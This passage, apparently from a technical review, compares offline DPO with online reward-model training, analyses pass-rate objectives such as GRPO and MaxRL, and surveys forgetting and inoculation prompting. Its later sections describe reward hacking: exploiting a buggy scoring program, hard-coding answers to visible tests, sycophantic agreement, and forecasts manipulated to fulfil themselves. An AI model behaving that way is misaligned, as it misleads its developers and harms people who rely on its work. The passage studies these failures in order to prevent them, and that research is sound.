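Swamy and colleagues tested the equivalence under conditions as close to the theorem's as they could arrange. They trained Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning and then learned from the same human comparisons in one of two ways.

Offline training applied DPO to the comparisons. Online training first fitted a reward model, which started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and had one extra linear layer to output a score. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. The two approaches usually use different optimisers, but here both used DPO, with the same hyperparameters and number of updates.

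Online training still had a higher win rate, by 10 to 12 points, whether the models trained on all the comparisons or only a fraction of them. GPT-4o was the judge, and the experiments used three random seeds. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the human comparisons did. The online policies also scored better on the combined objective, so the result doesn't depend on using GPT-4o as the judge.

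(The policy wrote its 25 summaries once, before the updates began, to save computation. They were on-policy only at the first update, and continuous sampling might give a different gap.)

The result is puzzling because the reward model learned from the same comparisons as DPO. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing those comparisons can't add information about what people prefer, and neither can sampling more summaries and scoring them with the reward model. Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations.

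### Five explanations that fall short

Samples from the current policy might be valuable in themselves because they reveal the policy's mistakes, but Swamy and colleagues reply that the labels on those samples come from a reward model that contains no new information. Given the reward model, one could in principle compute the optimal policy without sampling, by working back from the last token with the soft Bellman equation. This argument is sound if computing power is unlimited, but it is less persuasive for real training, where nobody can carry out that calculation.

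Another possibility is that DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference policy. In the earlier example, "31" could take 99% of the probability without affecting the loss. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof that DPO needs the comparisons to cover more of the possible answers than online methods do. They accept that this contributes to the gap, but in earlier work, adding an explicit reverse KL penalty to DPO did not close it completely, and SimPO performs well without a reference policy. They also point out that both arms of their experiment used the same regulariser. This last point is weaker, because the regulariser acts only on answers in the training data. In online training, the policy generates those answers, so the regulariser acts where the proof shows it is needed.

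Online training might also make the optimiser's problem easier. Both arms used the same optimiser, but redundant data can still reduce the computation needed to find a solution, just as filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier even if the original squares already determine the solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the fine-tuning set, which nearly tripled the online data. The win rate barely changed.

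Online training after DPO still improved the policy when the data was less varied, which counts against the explanation that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The human comparisons involved summaries from many different models, so Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation on a narrower dataset, in which the fine-tuned model alone wrote the pairs and GPT-4o chose the winners.

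Swamy and colleagues give too little weight to another result of the same test. Online training from the fine-tuned model had beaten DPO in the main experiment, but here it only roughly matched DPO. They call this unsurprising, because the reward model was just relabelling summaries from the same source. But if the reward model's judgement were the whole advantage, it should have helped here too. The lead disappeared when the offline data also came from the policy being trained, which suggests that the source of the summaries explained part of the original gap.

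The last of the five is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared three rewards built on the same network: the separate reward model's score, the policy's log-probability, and DPO's log-ratio to the reference policy. When they used each to pick the best of N summaries, the separate reward model's score gave the best picks, followed by the log-probability and then DPO's ratio. So the claim is true, but the three came in the same order on held-out human comparisons of familiar kinds of summaries. The better performance on unfamiliar answers may follow from the advantage on familiar ones, which still needs explaining.

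### Judging answers and producing them

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. In their example of a maze, judging a route only requires learning that good routes reach the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction to produce one.

This may be possible even when the reward model and the policy can represent equivalent functions, as the theorem assumes, because networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even if they are large enough to represent complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, the reward model will find something close to it. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage method is equivalent to direct training restricted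 to that smaller set if the reinforcement learning stage is exact and the implicit reward of the best policy in the set is simple. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction on direct training without first learning a reward.

DPO also learns a reward, but it doesn't have the same advantage. Its reward is a sum of token log-probabilities, each of which depends on how well the answer is likely to continue. As Blondel and colleagues showed, computing these log-probabilities from a reward requires a sum over all continuations, and a policy that learns from comparisons has to learn the result of that sum.

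Several experiments support the explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a larger one did no better. We would expect this if judging summaries is simple, although having too few comparisons could also stop a larger reward model from improving.

The explanation also predicts that the advantage disappears when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, with GPT-4o writing and ranking the training pairs. A round of online training then improved the DPO policy's win rate by about one point at most. Second, they made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human summary. A judge has to know that summary, and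 a model that knows it could write it out. Online training gave no improvement, although the policy could still be improved, since a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

These are good tests because the prediction could have failed. But the ROUGE-L result could also have occurred because the reward model learned the measure badly, which would have made online training useless however hard the summaries were to write. The two-word summaries may also have left less room for policies to differ in quality.

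A clear gain from online training on a task where judging is no easier than writing would refute the explanation. A gain on a task where the separate reward model was no more accurate than the implicit reward would also refute it, because the advantage is supposed to come from learning a better judge. Swamy and colleagues also predict a larger gain on tasks that need longer planning, and no gain with unlimited comparisons, since unlimited data would determine the best policy directly. In their experiments, the gain did not shrink as they added comparisons. They reply that eliminating it on summarisation would need far more data than the training set contains. That may be true, but it makes this prediction hard to test.

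### How accurate implicit rewards are

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* challenges one step in this explanation. Its theorem shows that a policy can have an accurate implicit reward without being able to produce good answers. The implicit reward depends on the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference policy's. A policy can therefore score every correct answer 1 point above every wrong one by multiplying the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is 7.39 at β = 0.5. If the reference policy is right once in a billion attempts, the new policy ranks every correct answer above every wrong one but is right only about seven times in a billion.

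An experiment confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. Pythia-1B was trained on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. Its implicit reward scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model generated no valid routes itself. A separate reward model, trained from the same starting point on the same data, scored the valid route higher in 98.0% of new pairs.

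If implicit rewards were less accurate because writing is harder to learn than judging, they should have been less accurate on this task, but they were not. The paper acknowledges that the difficulty of writing may still explain why the two methods produce different policies, but it attributes the lower accuracy of implicit rewards elsewhere to how the two kinds of reward respond to individual tokens.

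Suppose the training data rank "yes" above "no", and the test compares "sure" with "nope". A network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden representation. A language model also has a separate adjustable list for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its list and the hidden representation. When the hidden representations are fixed, training on "yes" and "no" changes only the lists for those two tokens. The scores of "sure" and "nope" stay the same, so their implicit rewards remain equal. A separate reward model uses a single adjustable list for all answers, and an answer's reward is the dot product of that list and the hidden representation of the whole answer. If "sure" has a similar representation to "yes", its reward rises as well. The paper proves this for one-token answers.

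With longer answers, the implicit reward can even move in the wrong direction. Raising the probability of one way of agreeing takes probability from other ways of agreeing, just as a cross-entropy step on "29" lowered the probability of "31". In one test, separate and implicit reward models learned to prefer four sentences that expressed agreement to four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds were always right on the original sentences. On paraphrases, the separate models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time.

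That test was artificial, with eight handwritten answers. The main experiments used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and two ordinary datasets, UltraFeedback for general chat and RewardMATH for mathematics. The figures are the percentages of pairs in which the better answer had the higher reward.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat comparisons | 75.2 | 64.6 |
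| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New comparisons from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

In the fifth row, the implicit reward was barely better than guessing on mathematics written in a different form, despite near-perfect accuracy on its own dataset. In the third row, the implicit reward did better than the separate reward model, which the paper does not explain. Implicit rewards are therefore not worse in general, but they depend more on wording. In two further controls, neither training the separate reward model on the representations of every token nor removing the reference policy from the implicit reward accounted for the difference.

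This could also explain part of the summarisation gap, since DPO may have learned which words appeared in the preferred summaries. But the two-word test favours Swamy and colleagues' account. The token problem occurs even in one-token answers, so it doesn't explain why the advantage of online training disappears when summaries become very short. The comparison is indirect, because one study measured reward accuracy and the other measured summary quality.

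### Which assumption each difference breaks

| Difference between the two methods | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| DPO moves probability to answers that the comparisons do not cover | Each optimum is unique |
| One-sided comparisons push DPO's implicit rewards towards infinity | An optimum exists at finite rewards |
| The reward model learns a simple rule that direct training does not find | Reward model and policy choose from equivalent functions |
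| Both rewards fit the training pairs but rank paraphrases differently | Each optimum is unique |

The table omits the condition proposed by Yang and colleagues because a reference policy that conflicts with human preferences breaks none of the assumptions. Both methods then have the same poor optimum.

Which assumption failed in the summarisation case depends on what caused the gap. If Swamy and colleagues are right, the reward model and the policy could represent equivalent functions, but training effectively limited the reward model to simple ones. If the cause was poor coverage or too much attention to wording, many policies had nearly the same loss on the comparisons, and the two methods produced different ones. More varied comparisons would help with coverage and wording, but if judging is easier to learn than writing, a developer with limited data should train a separate reward model.

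## Binary correctness rewards and the likelihood of a right answer

For mathematics and code, a developer often doesn't need to train a judge at all, because a program can check the answer. The reward is then 1 or 0, and the expected reward on a prompt is the pass rate. (Here p stands for the pass rate on one prompt, rather than for the data distribution.) Algorithms that train on such rewards differ mainly in how they rescale the reward before each update, and their designers usually justify the rescaling as a way to reduce noise. It also determines which increasing function of the pass rate, h, the algorithm maximises, as Davis and Recht showed. The objective is

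J(π) = E[h(p)], averaged over prompts

By the chain rule, the gradient of the objective E[h(p)] is E[h′(p) ∇p], so training weights a prompt with pass rate p by h′(p). Changing h changes the objective but not the reward function.

### Three algorithms and their functions

REINFORCE multiplies ∇log π(y|x) by the reward. Its average update is ∇p, so the weight is always 1 and h(p) = p.

Rejection sampling draws answers until it has a fixed number of correct ones, and then takes a cross-entropy step on those. A correct answer y turns up among them with probability π(y|x)/p, so the average step is

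Σ [π(y|x)/p] ∇log π(y|x) = (1/p) Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇p/p = ∇log p

where the sums run over the correct answers. The function is therefore the logarithm. In the prime-number example the average change to the scores is −0.60 for "27", 0.45 for "29" and 0.15 for "31", which is 1/0.4 = 2.5 times the average REINFORCE step.

GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a very large group the average is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the average leaves the expected update unchanged, so the result is

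∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2 arcsin √p]

and h is the arcsine of the square root, up to a factor. This is an idealisation. Real groups are small, and implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. As that constant grows, h becomes more like p itself.

Other divisors give other functions. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives roughly the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. Conversely, for any smooth h, Davis and Recht construct weights for the sampled answers, based on how many others in the group are correct, so that the average update approximates the gradient of h.

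### When the logarithm is a likelihood

If the checker accepts only the labelled answer "29", rejection sampling is the roundabout form of supervised learning that Davis and Recht describe. It takes an average of 3.3 samples to get each cross-entropy step on "29".

When "31" also counts as correct, the objective is log(0.3 + 0.1) = −0.92, and it does not depend on how the policy divides the 0.4 probability between the two primes. Davis and Recht therefore see no natural way to interpret the objective as maximum likelihood unless there is only one correct answer. They compare it to classification problems in which several labels are acceptable.

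*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) defends the likelihood reading by treating the final answer as the data and the reasoning before it as a hidden variable. For a mathematics problem with one final answer, p is then the probability of that answer, summed over every chain of reasoning that reaches it. JEPO bounds the same quantity from below using log-probabilities, while here the developer estimates it by sampling and checking. The reading suits such problems well but is strained for "Name a prime number between 20 and 40", which has several right answers, so the only possible datum is that the answer was right.

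### Maximum likelihood with a fixed number of samples

Waiting for one correct answer takes 1/p samples on average, which is 2.5 at a pass rate of 0.4 and 100 at a pass rate of 0.01. If the model can't solve the problem, the wait never ends. Tajwar and colleagues instead fix the number of samples, N, and work out which objective results. They start from the series

log p = −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

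The probability that k samples all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 1 minus pass@k. Taking gradients gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

REINFORCE follows the first term alone, so they call ordinary reinforcement learning a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. Their method, MaxRL, keeps the first T terms. The estimators look almost the same. With K for the number of correct answers among the N samples,

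REINFORCE: (1/N) Σ rᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|x)

MaxRL: (1/K) Σ rᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|x), or zero if K = 0

If three of eight samples are correct, REINFORCE gives each of the three a weight of 1/8 and MaxRL gives each a weight of 1/3. The main theorem states that the average MaxRL update is exactly the gradient of the series cut off after T = N terms. The proof has three steps:

1. If at least one sample is correct, the correct samples are draws from the policy conditioned on being correct, so the expected average of their gradients is ∇log p, as in rejection sampling.
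2. At least one sample is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and otherwise the update is zero. The overall average is therefore ∇p × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]/p.
3. The fraction is the sum of the geometric series 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Since ∇pass@k = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p, the k-th term of that series times ∇p is ∇pass@k divided by k.

Extra samples make REINFORCE's estimate of a fixed gradient less noisy. In MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log p.

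Davis and Recht derived the exact function for rejection sampling with M samples, which equals the MaxRL objective with M terms plus the constant 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. Tajwar and colleagues understate this earlier analysis by describing it as a result about the limit of many samples, but their expansion in pass@k and their experiments are new. *RL2ML* (2026) extends the idea to a wider family of finite-sample objectives between expected reward and maximum likelihood.

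The version of MaxRL used in training also subtracts the average of ∇log π over all N samples, which has an expected value of zero. An answer's advantage is then its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by that average. GRPO divides by the standard deviation instead, so switching from GRPO to MaxRL changes one line of code. Training skips any prompt with no correct sample, dropping the subtracted term for that prompt too, and this removes the last term of the series. With 16 samples, the objective therefore has 15 terms.

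### The weight of a hard prompt

The table compares a prompt that the model solves 40% of the time with one that it solves 1% of the time. The weight h′(p) multiplies ∇p, which is small when the model almost always fails. The last two columns therefore give the gradient with respect to the log-odds of a correct answer, which is h′(p) × p(1 − p).

| Objective | Weight, p = 0.4 | Weight, p = 0.01 | Log-odds gradient, p = 0.4 | Log-odds gradient, p = 0.01 |
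|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, idealised | 2.04 | 10.05 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Logarithm | 2.5 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| MaxRL, eight terms | 2.46 | 7.73 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| GRPO, eight samples | 1.88 | 2.61 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

Under REINFORCE, the hard prompt has about 1/24 as much influence on the log-odds as the easier prompt, but it has more influence than the easier one under the logarithmic objective.

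Eight terms recover little of the logarithm's effect on a prompt the model solves 1% of the time. With eight samples, the model fails every time in 92% of batches, and rescaling eight zero rewards gives no training signal. Most of the remaining batches contain one correct answer, which MaxRL gives a weight of 1 instead of 1/8. The weight on a prompt can never exceed the number of terms, so matching the logarithm's effect on a 1% prompt takes hundreds of samples.

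GRPO favours hard prompts more than MaxRL with eight terms does only in the idealised case, where the algorithm knows the exact standard deviation. At a pass rate of 0.01 that standard deviation is 0.10, but a group of eight with one success has a standard deviation of 0.33. The last row therefore uses Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups, which lowers GRPO's weight on the hard prompt from 10.05 to 2.61.

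GRPO's idealised weight is symmetric around a pass rate of 0.5, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.99 gets a weight of 10.05, the same as a prompt at 0.01. Under the logarithm, the prompt at 0.99 gets 1.01. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this extra weight on nearly solved prompts contributes to the loss of diversity in GRPO training.

### The MaxRL experiments

The first experiment used a task where exact maximum likelihood is available. Tajwar and colleagues trained an image classifier (ResNet-50) from scratch on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with a reward of 1 for sampling the correct class. The initial pass rate was therefore about 0.001. At that rate the weight is 1 under REINFORCE, 32 under idealised GRPO and 641 under MaxRL with 1,024 terms. The results came out in the same order. REINFORCE hardly learned, GRPO improved but stayed well below cross-entropy, and MaxRL came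 close to cross-entropy once it had 1,024 or more samples per image. (Language models don't start reinforcement learning from random weights, so REINFORCE's failure here says little about how it would do on them.)

Next they trained a small, 3-million-parameter transformer to find routes through a million different mazes. They compared MaxRL with GRPO and RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with four. A longer run with smaller batches also included PKPO, which trains directly on pass@k (here k = 16). The figures are percentages of new mazes solved.

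| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 92.2 | 94.3 |

In one experiment, a 360-million-parameter model was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for up to 50 passes through the data. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about ten passes, while their pass@k fell far below the untrained model's. MaxRL was slower at first but overtook them after about 30 passes and kept improving.

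The largest runs trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1, and it improved pass@k over both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs. The GRPO model needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same pass@k. The claimed gain of up to 20 times in test-time efficiency comes from this comparison. On four other benchmarks, the GRPO model needed up to 20.5 times as many samples.

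That gain depends on a perfect checker at test time, because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is right. Lean proofs and some programming tasks have such a checker, but most questions don't, and a common substitute is to take the most frequent of many answers. With that method, the 4B model scored 14.0% on BeyondAIME after MaxRL and 7.0% after GRPO. The gains were smaller on MATH-500 (74.0% against 72.4%) and AIME 2025 (26.7% against 23.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30).

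The GRPO runs also had no KL penalty. Kruszewski and colleagues found that a GRPO run with a KL penalty lost little coverage in theorem proving, so a fairer test of MaxRL would include such a run. Step size is another possible confounder, because MaxRL produced larger gradients than GRPO in the Qwen3 runs and the published settings list one learning rate for both.

Comparing MaxRL with the function √p is more informative about the weights themselves. The weight from √p rises on hard prompts roughly as GRPO's does, but it does not rise again on easy ones. MaxRL clearly beat √p on the mazes and on GSM8K, and matched or beat it with the 4B model, so GRPO's extra weight on nearly solved prompts can't be the whole reason for MaxRL's advantage over GRPO.

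### Whether any function is better in general

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any increasing function h of the pass rate over the pass rate itself. On a single prompt, every such h ranks policies in the same order, and a model expressive enough to solve every prompt has the same optimum under all of them. They expect the best choice of h to depend on the task, and add that the choice may still affect how optimisation proceeds.

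If the model can't solve every prompt, the choice of which ones to leave unsolved depends on the function. Suppose a model can reach only one of two outcomes on an easy prompt and a hard one.

| Pass rates (easy, hard) | Sum of p | Sum of 2 arcsin √p | Sum of log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.01 | 0.91 | 2.70 | −4.71 |
| 0.80, 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.67 | −3.22 |

REINFORCE and idealised GRPO both favour the first outcome, while the logarithm favours the second. The first is better for a user who asks each question once. A user who can sample 100 answers and check them all will solve the easy problem under either outcome, but will solve the hard one with probability 0.63 under the first and 0.99 under the second. The right choice of function therefore depends on how people will use the model.

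This trade-off doesn't explain the MaxRL results, however. MaxRL beat RLOO at pass@1 and PKPO at pass@16, even though each of those algorithms directly maximises the measure it lost on. On the training prompts, an algorithm that had found the optimum of its own objective could not lose on that objective. Some of MaxRL's advantage on new problems could come from better generalisation, but it also produced at least one correct sample on more of the training prompts than GRPO did, and the gap persisted as training went on. This is probably because a stronger signal from rare successes turns unsolved prompts into solvable ones, which then provide more signal. That would be an effect on optimisation, which Davis and Recht's argument allows for.

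### Evidence from other experiments

Other comparisons find more of a trade-off than Tajwar and colleagues did. Song and colleagues ran MaxRL and REINFORCE in their unified trainer, with ordinary text making up 2% of the training mixture. REINFORCE had slightly higher accuracy on mathematics (24.81% against 23.99%) and a lower loss on held-out text, while MaxRL had higher coverage. The accuracy difference is small, but it conflicts with the claim that MaxRL is at least as good on every measure. No independent group seems to have repeated the Qwen3 comparison with GRPO.

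*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports a similar pattern for objectives based on pass@k, the terms that make up the MaxRL series. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.7% at pass@1 after GRPO and 39.9% after MaxPO, the paper's method. At pass@256, MaxPO scored higher, with 74.3% against GRPO's 69.3%. This moderate gap in coverage corresponds to a large difference in the number of samples needed. MaxPO scored 67.5% with 64 samples and 71.1% with 128, so it would need about 90 to match GRPO's score with 256.

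The best weight for hard prompts seems to depend on the model. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (*Don't Let Gains FADE*, 2026) trained two models on 25,000 competitive programming problems with weights that peaked at different pass rates. They measured the peak by the quantity in the last two columns of the weight table. A peak between 0.3 and 0.5 gave the best pass@1 and pass@100. The 7-billion-parameter model benefited from a peak at the harder end of that range, and the 32-billion-parameter model from one in the middle. By the same measure, MaxRL with 16 samples peaks at a pass rate of 0.17, which may be too low for this kind of task.

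Decugis and colleagues argue that a model learns more from each correct answer to a hard prompt, but such answers are so rare that the gradient is noisy, and fewer prompts contribute to each update. The balance also shifts as the model improves and fewer prompts remain hard. They therefore start with more weight on hard prompts and reduce it as pass rates rise, while separately adjusting the weight on wrong answers. At 7 billion parameters, this schedule reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting.

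The function h describes only the average update, so other factors matter too. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained only on its correct answers, with a reward of +1, to one trained only on its wrong answers, with a reward of −1. Their objectives, p and −(1 − p), differ by a constant, so the average updates are the same. In the prime-number example, both change the scores by −0.24, 0.18 and 0.06.

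The two methods nevertheless gave very different results. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on correct answers raised pass@1, but pass@k fell below the untrained model's once k exceeded 8. Training on wrong answers raised pass@1 by a similar amount and kept pass@256 at or above the untrained model's level. Zhu and colleagues explain this by looking at single updates. A step towards a sampled "29" lowers the score of "31", while a step away from a sampled "27" raises the scores of both primes. The two methods agree only on average over all the answers the model might sample, and each real update uses just eight per prompt.

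*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B-Base by maximum likelihood on answers saved from MaxRL, GRPO and RLOO runs on the same model. Fine-tuning separately on each run's answers, in their original order, recovered the performance of all three runs and exceeded their pass@k at large k on two mathematics benchmarks. A cross-entropy loss can therefore reproduce much of what these reward-based algorithms achieve, provided that one of them has already generated the data.

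## What a reward function over outputs and contexts leaves out

Fine-tuning recovered the performance of those reinforcement learning runs because it used the answers the runs found. Other correct answers to the same problems would also have received a reward of 1, but they might have produced a different model. A reward function r(x,y) does not specify how the learner gets access to the score, who wrote the output, or which prompt precedes the output in the update. It also does not determine what the trained model will pursue in situations where nobody computes a reward.

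### Where the score comes from

Some training signals specify what the learner should have output, while others only score what it did output. The example "29" gives a right answer even if the model would have written "27". A checking program given "27" returns only 0, which doesn't reveal either prime. In this respect, pretraining on web text resembles training on labelled examples, because the text supplies the correct token at every position. On-policy distillation mixes the two kinds, since the teacher's probabilities show what the student should have written.

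Cross-entropy training and reinforcement learning can have the same reward function. A function that gives 1 to "29" and 0 to everything else contains the same information as the label "29". Cross-entropy training uses the label directly, while reinforcement learning evaluates the function only on the answers the model samples.

This difference matters when the scoring program has a bug. Suppose it crashes on a stray quotation mark and then returns 1 by default. If the model ever writes one, reinforcement learning makes such outputs more likely. Cross-entropy training on "29" makes them less likely, because the loss depends only on the probability of "29".

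A stronger argument for supervised training assumes that a secure program only compares the model's output with a label, and that nothing else sees the output during training. Under these conditions, the model cannot learn to exploit or tamper with its score, or to make predictions that bring about their own outcomes. The argument is sound, but it relies largely on this isolation, which labels alone do not provide.

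Suppose a model forecasts the probability q that a bank will fail, and nervous depositors read the forecast, so the actual chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.8q. Supervised training treats each outcome as unaffected by the forecast and moves q towards the observed frequency of failure. Training settles at q = 0.5, where the forecast is accurate only because of its effect on depositors. A forecast of 0 would have led to a 10% chance of failure.

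Now suppose reinforcement learning maximises the logarithmic score of the same forecast, taking into account how the forecast affects depositors. The average score is −0.69 at q = 0.5 and −0.46 at q = 0.96, where the bank fails 87% of the time. A forecast of 0.04 scores equally well. The reward is therefore higher for an extreme forecast, which makes the outcome easier to predict, even though the forecast is no longer accurate.

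Supervised training has no such preference, but it can still produce a harmful forecast. If depositors panic only when the forecast q exceeds 0.5, the chance of failure might be 0.9 above that threshold and 0.1 below it. Both 0.9 and 0.1 are then accurate forecasts, and training with small steps reaches whichever is on the same side of the threshold as the initial forecast. If regulators instead rescue the bank whenever q exceeds 0.5, there may be no accurate forecast, in which case training moves q back and forth around the threshold.

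Training on outcomes that predate the forecast avoids these problems, but retraining on text written after a model's release may not, because the model's outputs can influence that text.

### Who wrote the outputs

A correct answer has a reward of 1 whether the model sampled it or the developer took it from a file. The source can still affect catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses older abilities as it learns a new task. The reward covers only the new task, so it does not measure forgetting.

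In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Both methods used the same prompts, and GRPO used a binary correctness reward with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at similar accuracy on the new task.

As accuracy on the new task rose, average performance on six older benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the older benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model showed the same pattern.

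To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a smaller task with many correct solutions. A network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so "2" and "8" are both correct for a picture of a 4. The network had also been trained earlier to recognise clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that ability it lost. Supervised training used one arbitrary set of correct labels, while reinforcement learning allowed any correct answer.

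The KL divergence between the initial and final models on the new task predicted forgetting under both methods. A curve fitted to this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task and 71% in the language-model experiments. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the digit task.

Two further experiments suggest that the distribution the model learns matters more than the algorithm. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels for the digit task that would keep the network closest to its starting point. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning.

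In the prime-number example, policies with full reward also differ in their distance from the reference policy. Among them, KL(π‖π₀) is lowest for the filtered model, at 0.92. It is 1.20 for always answering "29" and 2.30 for always answering "31". Fine-tuning can train a model toward any of these policies, depending on the examples.

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning by lowering the probability of wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues used the science task to test whether this explains its advantage. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, which never directly penalises a sampled answer, behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, trained on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. These results suggest that the advantage depends on the source of the answers rather than the use of wrong ones, but they come from one task and one small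 model. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that Lai and colleagues, in concurrent work, attribute the advantage to learning from wrong answers.

Their theoretical explanation is less secure. They state a theorem that, under suitable conditions, policy gradient converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀). The proof alternates between two projections, one onto the correct answers and one back onto the policies the model can represent. This describes repeated rejection sampling and refitting better than small gradient steps.

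In the prime-number example, small steps keep increasing the ratio of "29" to "31", so they do not converge to the filtered model. At a pass rate of about 99%, the divergence is about 1.0, compared with about 0.85 for a policy with the same pass rate and the original ratio. With unlimited training it approaches 1.20, the same as for fine-tuning on "29" alone and far below the 2.30 for fine-tuning on "31" alone. Sampling from the model can therefore favour nearby solutions without finding the nearest one.

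(The theorem and the best empirical predictor also use opposite directions of the divergence. Averaging over the initial model's outputs predicted forgetting slightly better in the digit task than averaging over the final model's outputs, which the theorem minimises.)

### Which prompt the update uses

The context x is an argument of the reward function, but a developer can score an answer in one context and train the model on it in another. Let x be the prompt under which the model writes the answer, and x′ the prompt used in the update. The average update is

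E[r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x′)], with y drawn from π(y|x)

When x and x′ are the same, this is the ordinary policy gradient, and a constant reward produces no average change. When they differ, a constant reward of 1 gives a cross-entropy step that trains the model to behave under x′ as it already behaves under x, so subtracting a baseline in that case changes the average update, as it does with fixed examples.

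Recontextualisation uses this difference. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) explains that the model generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then is trained on them under prompts that permit it. If a few bad answers earn high rewards, the model learns to associate them with permission. It also learns from the good answers to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour.

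Inoculation prompting is a related method that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and removes the request afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When they kept the same answers but began every training example with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary prompts in English, often still in capitals.

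They suggest this is because the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. Suppose the data wrongly give "27" as the prime. The reference policy gives "27" a probability of 0.6, so a cross-entropy step raises its score by 0.4. If an added request for a wrong answer raises that probability to 0.95, the step is only 0.05. How much of this smaller step carries over to the original prompt depends on the network.

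Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four supervised settings, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, they trained Qwen-2-7B entirely on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. Asking for such programs during training made the model hard-code less and solve more problems correctly when prompted without the request. With two of the four instructions, it did better than the initial model, probably because it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad programs.

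Instructions that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where the initial model responded to the instructions. But small differences in wording could have large effects. In an experiment on agreeing with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

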